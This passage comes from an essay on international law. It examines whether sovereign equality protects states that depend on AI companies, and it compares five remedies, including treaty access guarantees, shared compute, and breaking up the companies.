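Equal standing lets a small state tax, regulate or expel a foreign company without asking the company's home state, because no other government has authority on its territory. In August 2023, for example, Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman that scanned people's irises and paid them in cryptocurrency. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the data it had collected there. Neither decision needed American permission. Without sovereign equality, the home state could claim a right to overrule such decisions, or to enforce its companies' claims with warships, as Britain, Germany and Italy did off Venezuela in 1902.

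Equal standing also lets a state object to the company's home state, in court where there is jurisdiction and in public where there is not. This matters more than the third premise suggests, because the home state made the final decision on access in 2025 and 2026. If Washington can make a company disable a model worldwide, a dependent state has to fear the US government as well as the company, and sovereign equality still applies between the two states. The argument overlooks this because it assumes that companies have replaced states as the superior powers.

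But a right to act is of limited use to a government that would lose too much by using it. Kenya did not depend on Worldcoin. Canada, a much richer country, dropped its tax on large technology companies' digital revenue in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, to save trade talks that President Trump had broken off over the tax. The tax was lawful under Canadian law, but Canada's equality with the United States did not protect it from that pressure. Lawyers could argue about whether the pressure broke the rule against coercion.

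Pressure of this kind also weakens the protection states get from the rule that they take on obligations only by consent. Under the American chip rules of January 2025, most countries could import chips equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s over three years before they needed licences. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, a government could double this amount by signing an agreement to align its export controls with American security standards. The US administration rescinded the rules that May. Any government that had signed would have consented in the legal sense, though with few alternatives.

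A state's voice also matters less when other governments make the rules without it. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven leading international AI governance initiatives. According to Chesterman, the G7 members were party to all seven, while about a hundred states were party to none.

So the third premise holds for some states and some services, for as long as it would take to replace the service. A company's power to withhold a service is comparable to a strong state's power to impose an embargo, but not to that state's power to invade, blockade or occupy. Sovereign equality still forbids those three acts, and it would be worth keeping even if it forbade nothing else.

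### Whether power should earn membership

Some people conclude instead that a company as powerful as a state should have a state's standing. Denmark's foreign minister came close to this view when he called technology companies "a new kind of nation".

Extending sovereign equality to companies because they are as powerful as states would destroy the principle. Sovereign equality protects Nauru because a state's standing does not depend on its strength, which is why Vattel could say that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. If equal status depended on power, weak states could lose it, and Nauru would have a much weaker claim than Nvidia.

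A company with a state's standing would also gain the four protections, mostly at the expense of the states where it operates:

- With no legal superior, it could claim immunity in foreign courts, so Australia could not fine it for what its agents did.
- If it took on obligations only by consent, it could refuse any tax or safety law it had not agreed to.
- It has no territory, but it might ask for its data centres to have the legal protection of embassies.
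- With a vote in the General Assembly, it could cancel out the vote of a country that depends on it.

An English court came close to granting the East India Company the first of these in the Nabob of the Carnatic's case.

States do not earn their standing either. The General Assembly admits dictatorships and countries with fewer people than some companies have employees. But what these countries have in common is unrelated to power. Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, the usual starting point, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Its standing exists so that the people living there have a government that can act for them. The employees and shareholders of OpenAI already have such governments. Pettit also holds that a group's freedom matters through its members. These people would not become freer as citizens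 if their company had a seat at the UN.

Companies can still speak at international meetings without being members, and states can keep control of who attends, as Daugirdas found they usually do.

Companies can have international duties without having a state's standing. The clearest precedent is the law on individuals, which since the Nuremberg trials of 1945–1946 has made them directly liable for war crimes and crimes against humanity. A general convicted by the International Criminal Court has broken an international duty, but having that duty does not make him the equal of a state. Lawyers like Alvarez worry that companies that accept the status of international persons will use it to claim more rights. But investment treaties gave companies rights without matching duties, so rights and duties can exist separately. A treaty could impose a few duties and state expressly that it confers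 no immunity, vote or right to sue.

### Five remedies and the four protections

All the main remedies require states to pass laws, make treaties, pool resources or bring claims, so they depend on the standing that sovereign equality gives states. Chesterman doubts that governments will do much without a crisis. The League of Nations was founded after the First World War and the UN after the Second, though he notes that states acted quickly to protect the ozone layer.

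| Remedy | No legal superior | Obligations only by consent | Authority over territory | Voice and standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct duties on AI companies | Makes some corporate threats unlawful | Little change | Protects government systems from intrusion | A claim against the company, if a court has jurisdiction |
| Stricter home-state duties | Gives the home state more control over its companies | Little change | Requires the home state to prevent serious harm | A claim against a legal equal |
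| Treaty guarantees of access | Limits the home state's freedom to cut off service | Fixes the terms, but perhaps at a high price | Little change | Consultation before restrictions |
| Shared capability | Makes it easier to refuse a demand | Improves the state's bargaining position | Keeps services under local or regional law | Depends on who governs the shared system |
| Breaking companies up | Reduces dependence on any one company | May bring better terms | Little change | No change |

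A treaty that put duties directly on AI companies could forbid them to break into government systems, require them to report an intrusion promptly to the state concerned, and forbid them to cut off essential public services without notice. Andreichyn and Demediuk propose a stronger version of the last duty. They would take the legal duty to keep supplying, which defence contractors often have, and extend it to any digital provider whose systems are critical to national defence, with penalties for providers that withdraw on their own initiative during active operations.

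A duty to keep a service running might not have helped Ukraine. SpaceX first supplied Starlink as emergency assistance, without a defence contract, and a company facing penalties for stopping might not have started. A strict duty would also prevent a company from withdrawing when an army used its product to commit crimes. The duty would need an exception for such cases, and someone other than the company and the army would have to decide when it applied. Companies would resist such duties, and the United States probably would too, having opposed binding international duties for companies since the 1970s. Even a willing company could not keep a service running if its home government ordered it to stop.

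Stricter duties for home states would deal better with intrusions. A home state would have to make its developers take precautions with their agents and warn other governments when something went wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski would add published criteria for restricting a model, continued access for allied cyber security agencies when the public loses it, and legal protection for developers that disclose incidents. Chesterman asks for enough transparency to trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state, which Australia would need for almost any claim.

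Governments that run their own cyber operations have a reason to object to a binding rule of sovereignty. Such a rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also restricts what it can do in other countries' systems (Kurosaki 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*). Dependent states should be careful about this remedy too, because a home state needs tighter control over its companies to prevent harm abroad, and it could use that control to cut foreigners off.

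Under a treaty guarantee of access, the home state would directly promise not to cut off access without cause. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such guarantees with security-of-supply agreements in energy and defence. They suggest that producer states should publish the grounds for any restriction, consult before imposing it, exempt allies and provide a remedy. An injured state could then bring a legal claim for a breach, if the treaty also gave a court or tribunal jurisdiction.

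The United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave in June 2026. It could also leave the treaty, as it left its treaty with Iran. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that assurances are never fully credible, and they think the problem is worse for AI than for satellites because the companies also have obligations to shareholders and creditors. Other states might also have to give up a lot in return for assurances. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its technological cooperation with China in return for American chips. A network of bilateral deals would favour countries with something to offer, so a treaty open to every state on the same terms would suit sovereign equality better, though the producer states have less reason to want one.

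Shared capability requires the least cooperation from the producer states. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model running on domestic machines as a fallback. They also recommend testing the switch regularly, so that ministries could keep working at reduced capacity after a cut-off. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep control of the systems they run on.

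Sharing the cost matters because the machines are expensive. A group of small states could afford the 64 or more specialised chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. Training a frontier model is much more expensive, since a cluster of 100,000 chips costs between $3 billion and $5 billion. A single frontier training cluster also uses at least 25 times as much electricity as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which uses about 5 megawatts. The European Union plans four or five centres of about 100,000 chips each for its members to share, but it will have to import the chips.

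This remedy comes closest to ending domination in Pettit's sense, because a government that can switch suppliers does not have to rely on anyone's goodwill. It can still make members newly dependent on whichever country hosts the shared machines, unless the members agree in advance who may use the machines in a crisis. Some officials will also object to the cost. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that a poor country would get more security today from patching its systems and managing its passwords than from training a model.

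The last remedy is to break the companies up. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many people concluded that banks too big to fail were too big, and Chesterman thinks the same of technology companies that are too big to regulate. American authorities have brought antitrust cases against Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta. In September 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised internet search declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Chesterman considers China the only country to have succeeded, and cites the division of Alibaba into six units. This was only a partial break-up, because the units stayed under one parent company, which later dropped plans to float some of them separately.

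Smaller companies would compete harder for foreign customers, and no single one could do as much damage by leaving. But only the home state, or a market as large as the EU, could force a break-up, and American officials would object that it helped China. Smaller developers might also struggle to pay for frontier training. The dependent state would still buy from companies under the same government, and a single export rule could stop ten American suppliers from selling to it as easily as three.
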